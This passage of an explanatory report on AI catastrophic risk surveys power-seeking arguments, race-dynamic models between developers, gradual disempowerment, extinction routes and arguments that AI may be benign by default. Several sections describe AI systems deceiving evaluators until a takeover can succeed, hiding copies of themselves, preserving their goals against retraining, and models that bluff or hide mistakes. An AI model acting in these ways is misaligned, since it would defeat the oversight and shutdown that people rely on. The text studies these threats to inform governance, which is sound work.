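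Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examined such choices much more generally, using decision trees and randomly generated goals. He concluded that the claim that agents pursue power by default contains at least some truth but may predict less than people assume, because many options, such as having a fortune or having a laboratory, cannot be ranked by power until we know what the agent wants. The prediction becomes firmer when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any outcome could bring about the one it likes best.

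Other philosophers find less support for the premise. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also started from random desires and found that rational agents lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping the desires they have, but he thinks this is at best weak support for expecting catastrophe. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, a system might let its developers retrain it, although it would still have uses for resources until then.

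Thorstad's main objection is that people conflate three claims: that power would help with most goals, that many agents will therefore seek some power, and that they will seek so much that humanity permanently loses its own. The first claim is easy to accept but gives little support to the last. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point about countries, which seek power without destroying every competitor.

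The bank example works only because Thorstad has values that count against robbery, and the second premise is about whether an AI system would have such values. Whether one premise is true therefore depends largely on whether the other is. If training leaves a system with no concern for people, very little would keep it from extreme power-seeking once it could succeed. If training leaves it with decent but imperfect values, the calculation about three outcomes is of little use in predicting its behaviour, because it assumes that the agent can gain power without sacrificing anything it cares about. Treating goals as random is a way to model our ignorance of them, but developers do not choose goals at random.

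Governments can make power harder for AI systems to get, even though it would still be useful to them. They could agree to keep AI systems away from weapons controls and power grids, and forbid them to hold money or run on unmonitored computers. Tarsney's result is a reason to think such limits matter, since the tendency to seek power is most predictable when nearly total power is within reach. The limits would have to apply widely, or a system could copy itself to wherever they were weakest. They would also make AI systems less useful. MIRI gives the extreme example of a system buried deep underground with no connections, which would be harmless but have no use.

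### 4. People notice too late or cannot respond

A system that meant to take power would have a strong reason to behave well until it could succeed. MIRI compares safety tests to watching someone play a board game, while they know you are there, to judge whether they would abuse high office. If this is right, the first informative test of a superintelligence would come when it could actually take over, and developers could not repeat that test after a failure. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a system that hides copies of itself on forgotten computers, hires people for small, innocent-looking tasks, and builds its own supply chains before anyone suspects it.

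All this requires AI to be skilled at deception from the start. MIRI itself says that the first systems to try deceiving their evaluators are relatively bad at it, though it warns observers not to take comfort from that. But clumsy attempts are also useful warnings, and people discovered the escapes of summer 2026. The premise is therefore much more plausible if AI moves quickly from clumsy to expert deception, perhaps because AI systems are doing the research themselves, than if the clumsy stage lasts for years.

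Noticing the danger would help only if people could act on it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible. In the first kind of case, people could cut off the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity that the system depends on. The measures range from isolating a single system to shutting down power and production, which would cause catastrophic damage in order to prevent something worse. Even a shutdown might fail if dormant copies of the system started up again when the electricity came back.

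Gruetzemacher therefore wants countries to prepare for a shutdown by installing physical switches that only people can operate and by protecting supplies of food and medicine. A shutdown would then do less harm, and leaders would be more willing to order one.

Much of this preparation is possible without a treaty, but a shutdown in one country would not stop a system with copies in several others. MIRI wants governments to build an international "off switch" by tracking the relevant chips and confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing is a modest start because either side could use it to send a warning, but it obliges neither to switch anything off. No agreement would help against a system nobody had detected, and leaders will find it harder to order a shutdown as their economies come to depend on AI.

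### The gradual route

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control without any deception or takeover. Their argument also works as a chain:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people.
2. AI can replace people in most of the roles that make them necessary.
3. As it does so, institutions serve people less, and changes in one make the others worse.
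4. People cannot stop the process before it becomes irreversible.

Economies and governments depend on people. Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the American economy, and about 60 percent of national income goes to labour. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even dictators need officials who could refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Norway is one exception. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can outlast some of the pressures that created them. A treaty could protect formal rights such as the vote, but it could not restore the bargaining power that people have when the state needs their work.

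Whether AI can replace people so widely is less certain. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the more complex ones to people. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for nearly all mental work, including complex work, and to be cheaper and easier to copy than a trained employee. Governments could slow the change by requiring human oversight of critical decisions or by taxing AI revenue to support human work. A country that did so alone would forgo some of the economic benefits, and the most powerful economies might then be those whose citizens had the least influence. Common rules across countries would reduce that disadvantage. But Kulveit and colleagues regard such limits mostly as stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it.

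Replacing lost wages could shift the problem from the economy to the state. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, people could still buy food, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even grow richer but lose their say over the future. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Countries could block one path to absolute disempowerment by jointly forbidding AI systems to own property, but each country would still have to keep its own government answerable to its citizens.

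Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the story leaves out society's reaction. In his reading, every feedback loop in the story makes matters worse, and people slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects public fears and organised resistance to change the course of AI, perhaps well before the technology is ready, and warns that they could also lead to serious conflict.

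Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would resist. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and that governments with AI surveillance could stop protests before they began. These mechanisms are plausible, but they do not show that resistance would fail, so the claim of irreversibility is the weakest part of the argument. Timing also matters, because strikes work while employers still need workers, and governments have most reason to sign a treaty protecting their citizens' influence while they still need those citizens.

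### Why aligning each system may not be enough

Humans could lose control even if the alignment problem were solved and every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. A company might tell its system to cut costs, and the system might replace the staff. Competitors would then have to do the same or lose business. A ministry might ask for faster legislation and get laws too complex for citizens to follow without help from another AI system. Together, such requests could produce a society in which ordinary people no longer matter, even though nobody asked for it.

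Kulveit and colleagues worry about what the people directing AI systems have incentives to ask for. Well-aligned AI would still help, because citizens could use it to see what was happening, bargain and organise. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates to represent people's interests in this way. But companies and governments would have capable systems too, and probably more of them.

Gradual disempowerment is a problem for much of current policy. The speakers at the Security Council and the signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian appeal mostly asked for tests of individual models, but a model could pass every test and still contribute to gradual disempowerment. Rules to prevent it would have to cover how institutions use AI, which governments usually regard as their own business.

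### From loss of control to extinction

Sienicki and Sienicki treat extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes that need separate evidence. People live in many places and under different conditions, so anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction has to explain why nobody would survive, not only why the disaster would be enormous.

In its 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined whether AI could use any of three known dangers to kill everyone. The study's lead author, Michael Vermeer, described the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American.

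- **Nuclear war** looked unlikely to do it. Even after an all-out exchange and the cold, dark years that might follow, some people would probably survive.
- **Engineered pathogens** were a greater threat. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of eight billion people would still leave 800,000, so an AI system would also have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves.
- **Deliberate damage to the climate** would have to go far beyond ordinary global warming, which would leave some regions habitable. It would take the large-scale manufacture of much more potent greenhouse gases.

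ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that the study concluded extinction would be extremely difficult to bring about but not impossible. An AI system would need to aim to kill everyone, control the necessary physical systems, win people's help while hiding its purpose, and keep running once nobody was left to maintain it. Lesser disasters would require less, and according to The Sociable, the researchers thought AI could cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to do so and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

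MIRI would dispute the first of those requirements, arguing that a superintelligence could kill everyone as a side effect, for example by building self-replicating factories whose waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable within months. RAND's three routes do not include this one, and no list of known dangers can rule out a method that only a superintelligence would find. But the appeal to unknown methods depends on the premise that AI will far surpass people in the physical world as well as on computers. To cause extinction, a side effect would also have to kill everyone without anything searching for survivors.

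People who survived an AI takeover might not be able to rebuild as survivors of a nuclear war could, because the system that defeated them would still be there and could stop them. Permanent disempowerment therefore requires fewer assumptions than extinction, and it is also an existential catastrophe. If humans lost control gradually, extinction could follow much later if people could no longer afford the land, energy and food they need.

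International rules that tighten control of nuclear weapons, dangerous pathogens and the most potent greenhouse gases could make the routes to extinction that RAND studied harder to use. They would do little to prevent disempowerment, because an AI system, or a society that no longer needed its citizens, could disempower people without killing anyone.

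## Why might competing developers take risks that none of them wants?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on frontier developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support. But wanting a slower pace does not guarantee one. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that each company may still expect its rivals to press ahead if it slows down.

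A race dynamic is competition that rewards developers for cutting back on safety to be first. The lack of common rules leaves governments badly prepared for dangerous AI and, where a race dynamic exists, also gives developers a reason to build AI that is more dangerous than any of them would like.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's own *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

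A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who builds the AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can win only with a safety level below *s* − Δ. It therefore compares two options:

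- Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), which is the chance that the leader's AI works times the value of a rival's success.
- Overtaking the leader is worth just under *s* − Δ, which is the chance that the follower's own AI works.

Overtaking is worthwhile if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader must keep its safety level at or below Δ/*e* to stay in front, and has no reason to go lower. Its safety level is therefore its lead divided by enmity, with a maximum of 1, which matches the paper's result.

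With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.4. That would be worth almost 0.4 to the follower, compared with 0.3 if the leader won. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

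At an enmity of 0.5, neither team wants this outcome, which is worth 0.4 to the leader and 0.2 to the follower. If a rule held both to total safety, the leader would still win, and the race would be worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the follower. At an enmity of 1, however, the follower gets nothing with or without the rule, so it has no reason to accept it. Rivals who could live with each other's success therefore have more to gain from an agreement than bitter enemies do.

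Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through joint projects, shared technology and common aims. They also recommend steering research towards methods where skill counts for more than risk-taking, because teams will skip fewer safety precautions if they gain little by doing so. The model shows whether each factor raises or lowers the risk, but it cannot predict the chance of a real disaster because nobody has measured the enmity between two companies or two governments.

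### What developers know about one another

The danger also depends on how much the teams know and how many of them there are. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these average chances of disaster when capabilities range from 0 to 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability, even its own | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
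| Each team knows only its own | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Every team knows all capabilities | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

The danger is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to gamble. More teams usually increase the danger, except when capability strongly affects who wins and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

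The result about information counts against more openness. At the Security Council, Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities, which would also let each developer see how close its rivals were. But the teams in this model choose their safety level once and cannot react to one another. Fudenberg and Koh studied two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while each watches the other's progress. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and if the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Restraint is harder to sustain if the firms can hide their progress until they deploy it, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

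Real companies release new AI systems often and can respond to each other, so the second model is closer to their situation. It supports openness, especially about systems that companies have built but not yet released.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that firms sometimes hold back without a government forcing them to. If the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only stable pattern. If it is high, the firms hold back, even though they care only about profit. In between, racing and restraint are both stable, and the firms may end up in either. Governance could do a lot of good in this middle range, because a rule might only have to move firms from racing to restraint. Rules also matter where the risk is low by the firms' standards, since a firm that counts only its own lost profits may accept a risk that is far too high for everyone else.

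*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how a common rule could reduce the risk from a race between three AI companies. The model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a rule that sets the same pace for all three, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4 percent.

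The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The figures are therefore not forecasts, and the model cannot show that companies will race, but it is useful for comparing remedies. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would still leave a 54 percent chance of catastrophe, because each would gain as much as before by going faster.

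Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised safety controls and audits, but the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so it does not slow the race in the model. Complete openness would slow it, because if every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and each would bear the full risk that its own research created. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, and what they do publish also reaches foreign rivals.

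### When developers disagree about the danger

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model know how dangerous their AI is and take the risk anyway. Real developers disagree about the danger, which can lead to disaster even if they all want only the common good. When any one of several actors can take a step that affects everyone, the most optimistic actor decides for all of them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse.

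Suppose several actors, none of them selfish or unusually reckless, are considering a step that would be harmful. Each judges it independently, sometimes too favourably and sometimes too harshly. If *p* is the chance that a given actor mistakes the step for a good one, the chance that at least one of *N* actors does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. In one example, *p* is about 16 percent. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent, and with ten it would be about 82 percent.

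Something similar happened in Australia. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there, but the country had hardly any until 1859, when a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, expecting them to do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors in this position should share their evidence, demand a stronger case for going ahead when many others could also act, or let the group decide. American microbiologists decided as a group in 1974, when they halted research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference the following year.

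Obeying national law is not enough when a risky step has effects across borders, because the country that views it most favourably will probably allow it. This is a strong argument for common rules on AI, even if no one is racing. But if a treaty needs every country's consent, the country that views it least favourably can block it, as a permanent member of the Security Council can block a resolution.

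Two objections limit the argument. Bostrom and colleagues raise one themselves, that people who defied the consensus brought about much of what we now regard as progress. They reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars in past centuries may have been too deferential for other reasons. The other objection is that the argument assumes the actors' errors are independent. AI developers read much of the same research and test their models in similar ways, so their mistakes probably overlap. This makes it less likely that one developer will take a reckless risk the others reject, but more likely that they will all make the same mistake.

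### The semi-anarchic default condition

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, puts these problems into a general account of why a technology might destroy the civilisation that invents it. He describes the present world order as a "semi-anarchic default condition" with three features:

- **Limited policing.** States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
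- **Limited global governance.** No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, especially where countries see their vital security at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many actors pursue money, power or status, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing in these conditions, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. By devastation he means that at least 15 percent of humanity dies, or that world economic output falls by more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks nobody can be confident that it is false.

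The race between developers results mostly from the second and third features. Limited policing would matter more if small groups could build or run dangerous AI, and correcting it might require intensive surveillance, which has its own dangers.

Bostrom illustrates the coordination problem with an altered version of the first nuclear test. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, checked whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and calculated that it would not. He imagines that they had instead found a 1 percent chance of ending all life, and that ruling it out would have taken ten more years. They would have wanted humanity to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler would not, and might have gone ahead for that reason.

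He contrasts this with bad luck, where even well-coordinated actors would have gone ahead because they underestimated the danger. Missing governance will be part of the cause if AI causes a catastrophe through a race. But if everyone misjudges the technology, a world government might make the same mistake, and common rules would help only if they gave researchers time to discover the error.

Bostrom doubts that countries can wait until a danger is obvious and then cooperate, since treaties take years to negotiate and the warning may be short. During the Cold War, both superpowers knew that nuclear war could destroy them, and they still kept most of their weapons. Yet his account also offers some encouragement, since no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and only nine have them, partly because of treaties. Countries achieved this without a world government, but building a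 bomb takes materials that are hard to produce, and building advanced AI may not always require such scarce inputs.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a game of trust?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In a trust game, each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust game. The first row below uses their illustrative payoffs, and the second changes only the payoff for racing alone.

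| Game | Both hold back | Only one races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | 10 each | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 each | 12 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each |

They think racing alone is worth so little because countries have a reason to race only if superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage, and a system that could defeat any army would also be the worst one to lose control of. Its developers would probably have built it too quickly to learn how to control it. A government that believed an unsafe win would destroy it would not want to win that way.

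Even in a trust game, each government needs some confidence that its rival will hold back. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it sees more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. If racing alone were worth 9, this would still be a trust game, but the threshold would rise to 50 percent.

Governments may also think that winning the race would probably turn out well even if their AI were unsafe. In another example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it refrains, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which it regards as equally disastrous. It therefore goes ahead, despite a 10 percent chance of human extinction. Inspections could reverse this decision, without making AI any safer, by convincing the United States that the chance of China going ahead was below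 10 percent.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) takes the opposite view, that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma and a harder one than nuclear arms control. Players who face each other repeatedly in such games can sometimes keep cooperating, but only if they are patient, expect the game to continue indefinitely and can see what the others do. Dasdan argues that AI development does not meet these conditions, and cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. The comparison is weak on the central point, because a drone is dangerous mainly to the enemy, whereas an AI system that escaped control would threaten the country that built it.

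Both descriptions may be right under different conditions. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two states that can either pause or race, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Four patterns emerged:

- **Harmony.** Both states fear catastrophe so much that each pauses whatever the other does.
- **Trust.** Both would rather pause together, but each fears that the other will race.
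- **Preemption.** Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- **Subversion.** The leader pauses, and the weaker state races to overtake it.

The outcome depends on the gap between the two states, the advantage of winning, uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and above all how bad each state thinks losing control of it would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, citing open letters and opinion polls. Anthony Aguirre is one of Roussel's co-authors, and his institute organised some of those letters and campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The evidence also comes mostly from scientists and the public, whereas the model requires governments to be afraid, and Trump has ruled out a slowdown.

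*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also studied how people play a simplified AI race. Participants were willing to reciprocate their opponent's earlier choices, which suggests that one side's restraint can encourage the other's. However, those who were behind leaned more towards the unsafe option. This evidence is limited because nobody in the experiment risked losing a war or their life.

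### Competing on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that safety has no commercial value and only slows a team down. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that AI must be safe in at least some respects to work well in the real world. Companies lose customers if their products ignore instructions or delete files, and Amodei hopes for a "race to the top" in which companies compete to be safest.

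This objection shows that the model exaggerates the pressure to drop every precaution. But customers pay mainly for the kinds of safety they notice. Someone who buys from the most careful company is just as exposed to a catastrophe caused by another company's system, so the market does little to reward companies for preventing one. Competition could therefore make AI more reliable in everyday use while weakening precautions against rare disasters.

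### Does a lead allow caution?

In the two-team model, the leader no longer needs to sacrifice any safety once its lead is at least as large as the enmity between the teams. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in 2024 for racing against China. He wrote that a "healthy lead" would let the United States give up some of its advantage to improve safety when it mattered most, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength.

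Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find several weak points in this plan. It assumes that China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm China at an acceptable cost. It also assumes that the American government would use its lead for safety, though they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in it. A monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator come to power in the United States.

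A national lead also does little for companies that compete with one another at home. Even if the United States is far ahead of China, Anthropic may have almost no lead over OpenAI, and how careful a company can be depends on its lead over its nearest rival.

A lead also does not make the followers careful. A state that falls behind may race harder, as in the subversion pattern, and participants who fell behind in the experiment did the same. A slower developer could still release a dangerous system later, unless the leader used its advantage to prevent this. Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out this risk because it assumes that only the first AI matters. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects aimed at human-level AI in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

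### Are the United States and China racing?

The "triple risk" in the title of Rendall and colleagues' October 2026 paper is the risk of being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of AI. At most one country can win a race, and it might not be the one that started it. A race could lead to war because AI is much harder to count than missiles, so each side may overestimate its own strength or fear that the other is about to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either side would attack a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, but they think an attack would become more likely if the other side's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly.

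The third danger did not exist in earlier arms races. A race leaves less time and money for safety research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to work together. But the other two dangers do not depend on misaligned AI, so even someone who expects AI to do what its developers intend has a reason to avoid a race.

Rendall and colleagues are not convinced that the United States and China are racing yet. They see less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and in public China does not talk or act as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They also note that the United States had repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports, although it tightened them again in November, after their paper appeared. China's public behaviour is weak evidence about any secret programme. But if Rendall and colleagues are right, American talk of a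 race could help start one, because China may feel forced to respond.

Proposals to slow down can also arouse suspicion. When Amodei proposed one, the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto's newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge.

One remedy that Rendall and colleagues propose is for countries to give away any solution to alignment that they find, which would not need a treaty. Each has a reason to do so, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. The United States did something similar in the Cold War, when it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues call this the flipside of the unilateralist's curse, because one country that solved the problem could make all the others safer. Sharing would work best if the solution took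 little time or money to use, because a country that was behind would still be tempted to do without one that slowed it down.

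## What are the arguments that AI will be benign by default?

A race between developers is dangerous only if hasty work produces dangerous AI, and some researchers and commentators doubt that it would. They expect advanced AI to be safe because of what intelligence is, what models learn from human writing, or how engineers deal with faults. If they are right, the lack of global rules matters much less. "By default" can mean that AI will be safe with no special effort, that it will be safe enough with the effort developers make anyway, or only that people will be able to manage its failures. An argument for one of these claims may not support the others.

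### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with ambition. Humans want power and status because those desires helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. A machine didn't evolve that way, so it could be brilliant at solving problems without wanting to rule anyone. A stronger version of the argument holds that intelligence itself brings benevolence. Both versions support the boldest claim, that AI will be safe with no special effort.

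However, Steven Byrnes (2026) points out in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that evolution gave humans social instincts as well as ambition, and that these instincts keep most people from being ruthless. A machine with no evolutionary past would lack both the ambition and the compassion. It could still seek power as a means to some other goal, as Bostrom argued, and it would have no instinct against harming people along the way. Byrnes makes a similar complaint about LeCun's proposed design for autonomous machine intelligence. Machines that search for plans to achieve an objective will use any means that work unless programmers prevent it, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to do that.

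Replying to Yudkowsky on Econlib in 2016, the economist Bryan Caplan called AI being "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, since no species is automatically nice, including ours. He thought concern was justified only if there was a real chance that AI would be dangerously unkind, which he found plausible. People can live among others who are not automatically nice largely because no one is strong enough to ignore everyone else, but a superintelligence might be. Pinker and LeCun give a good reason not to expect AI to have a desire to rule, but most arguments that AI could take over do not depend on such a desire.

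The stronger version is less convincing because, as Bostrom points out, an agent can plan very well and still not care about morality. Even optimists now tend to accept this in principle, and instead base their optimism on how developers build language models.

### Norms from human text

Developers make a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, a network learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. In post-training, developers use feedback to make the model helpful and discourage harmful answers. In their 2023 essay *AI Is Easy to Control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that this process gives developers far more influence over an AI than parents have over a child, because developers can inspect and adjust every number in the network. They also expected models to learn human values early, since human writing is full of them.

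Harry Law argues in *Alignment By Default?* (Cosmos Institute, 2026) that to predict text well, a model has to learn that a promise binds the speaker, that an accusation calls for an answer, and that an excuse accepts a standard while asking for an exception. Pre-training therefore gives it what he calls a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do and what they consider reasonable. Post-training then selects among behaviours the model already has, so it does not need to create good ones from nothing. Law accepts that intelligence and goals can vary independently in theory, but thinks this is a misleading guide to systems that learn from human writing, which he expects to be at least partially aligned.

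Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, goes further. He finds current models kind and a little naive, like "the world's smartest 12-year-old". He thinks they learn good and bad in pre-training, and that fairly simple training then steers them towards the good. He expects the next model to be just as easy to steer, so developers could use each aligned model to help supervise its successor. He says he is fairly but not fully convinced, and he still wants developers to take all the obvious precautions. His argument therefore supports the second sense of "benign by default", in which AI is safe with the effort developers make anyway.

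One objection is that models may behave well only because they are too weak to take over. Garriga-Alonso replies that they are also too weak to hide plans for a takeover, since much of their reasoning appears as readable text, and that nobody had seen a model plotting one. This reply is reasonable while models reason in the open, but it is much less reassuring about a later model that can hide its reasoning.

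Law raises a different objection to his own view, which is that a model that can imitate anyone may not be committed to any of the norms it has learned, just as an actor who plays saints and villains equally well is not necessarily a saint. He answers that a model must absorb the whole range of human judgement before post-training can bring out the helpful part. That may explain why post-training works so well, but it does not show that the helpful role will last. Law also says that surprisingly little further training can remove a model's safe behaviour, leaving a system that understands norms but no longer follows them.

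Human writing also records much cheating and cruelty, and Law agrees that models "inherit all of us". When they bluff, cut corners or hide mistakes, he sees the habits of overworked and badly supervised employees, which call for clearer instructions, better reviews and rewards for honesty. *Monday AI Radar 22*, a newsletter, contrasts this with the view of the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that such everyday misalignment could become catastrophic if developers do not fix it. Familiar faults are easier to understand than alien ones, but they are not always safer. People tolerate a colleague who cuts corners because one colleague can do only limited damage.

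The pre-training text also includes science fiction and research about AI turning on people. When developers then tell a model to answer as an AI assistant, it may misbehave because it has learned to associate AI with misbehaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) calls this self-fulfilling misalignment. The paper also cites evidence that models tend to slip back towards what they learned in pre-training even after developers train them further, which helps Law's case if they mostly learned decency. But if self-fulfilling misalignment is a strong effect, safety would depend on developers choosing their pre-training text with care.

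Law names two findings that would count against his view. One is that, before post-training begins, models behave no more like people under some prompts than under others. The other is that developers can align an AI that has never learned from human data as easily as they can align a language model. These would be fair tests of whether human text helps with alignment, but neither would show that it helps enough. Human text could make alignment much easier and still leave it too hard for a company that is rushing.

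### Would a superintelligence still imitate people?

Byrnes accepts that imitation protects people from today's models, because most of the humans they imitate are not ruthless. He also agrees that ruthlessness is a strange and specific thing to expect of a mind. But he expects it of superintelligence, because such a system would have to do things like build innovative companies over many years or invent new sciences. An AI that chose its actions at random would never manage this, so something has to explain how it finds actions that work.

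He sees only two workable explanations. An AI can imitate skilled people, or it can aim for certain results and search for actions that produce them, which he calls consequentialism. Such searches tend to turn harmless aims into ruthless ones. An AI that aims to make someone happy might forcibly drug that person, and an AI taught that lying is bad may learn only that getting caught is bad.

He argues that imitation cannot take an AI far beyond what people already know. If language models keep relying on imitation, they will never become superintelligent, and developers will eventually build another kind of AI that does not rely on it. If developers do make language models superintelligent, they will have done it by making the models pursue results. Either way, the AI would no longer rely on imitation, which is the source of today's good behaviour.

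In a discussion below his post, Byrnes imagines putting millions of language models in a sealed virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans invented language, science and industry without outside help. To do the same, the models would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep, and he thinks only testing ideas by their results could work reliably for so long. What the models had learned from human text would matter less with each century.

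A reader answers that humans pursue results too, and their social instincts usually stop them from being ruthless. A model that had absorbed something like those instincts from human text might keep them as it learned to pursue results. *We're not on track to explore the whole design space*, a LessWrong post, gives another reason for hope. Training is expensive and each model builds on the last, so the first superintelligence will probably be a recognisable descendant of today's models rather than a random pick from all possible minds.

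Byrnes's weakest premise is that language models owe almost all their abilities to imitation. He wrote this in February 2026, and the same reader objected that developers were already relying more and more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results. If so, models can gain more of their abilities from reinforcement learning than he allows without becoming ruthless in everything they do. But the change also weakens Law's argument, as a commenter on the Cosmos Institute essay pointed out, because what a model learned in pre-training may matter much less after heavy training of another kind. Law says he does not know whether the present pattern will hold. The norms in human text are a good reason to expect decent behaviour from systems like today's, but a weaker reason the more future systems differ from them.

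### Human values as a natural concept

An AI might also come to share human values without imitating anyone. In *Alignment By Default*, John Wentworth (2020) thought there was about a 10 percent chance that researchers would produce aligned AI if they simply kept enlarging neural networks and using whatever seemed to work.

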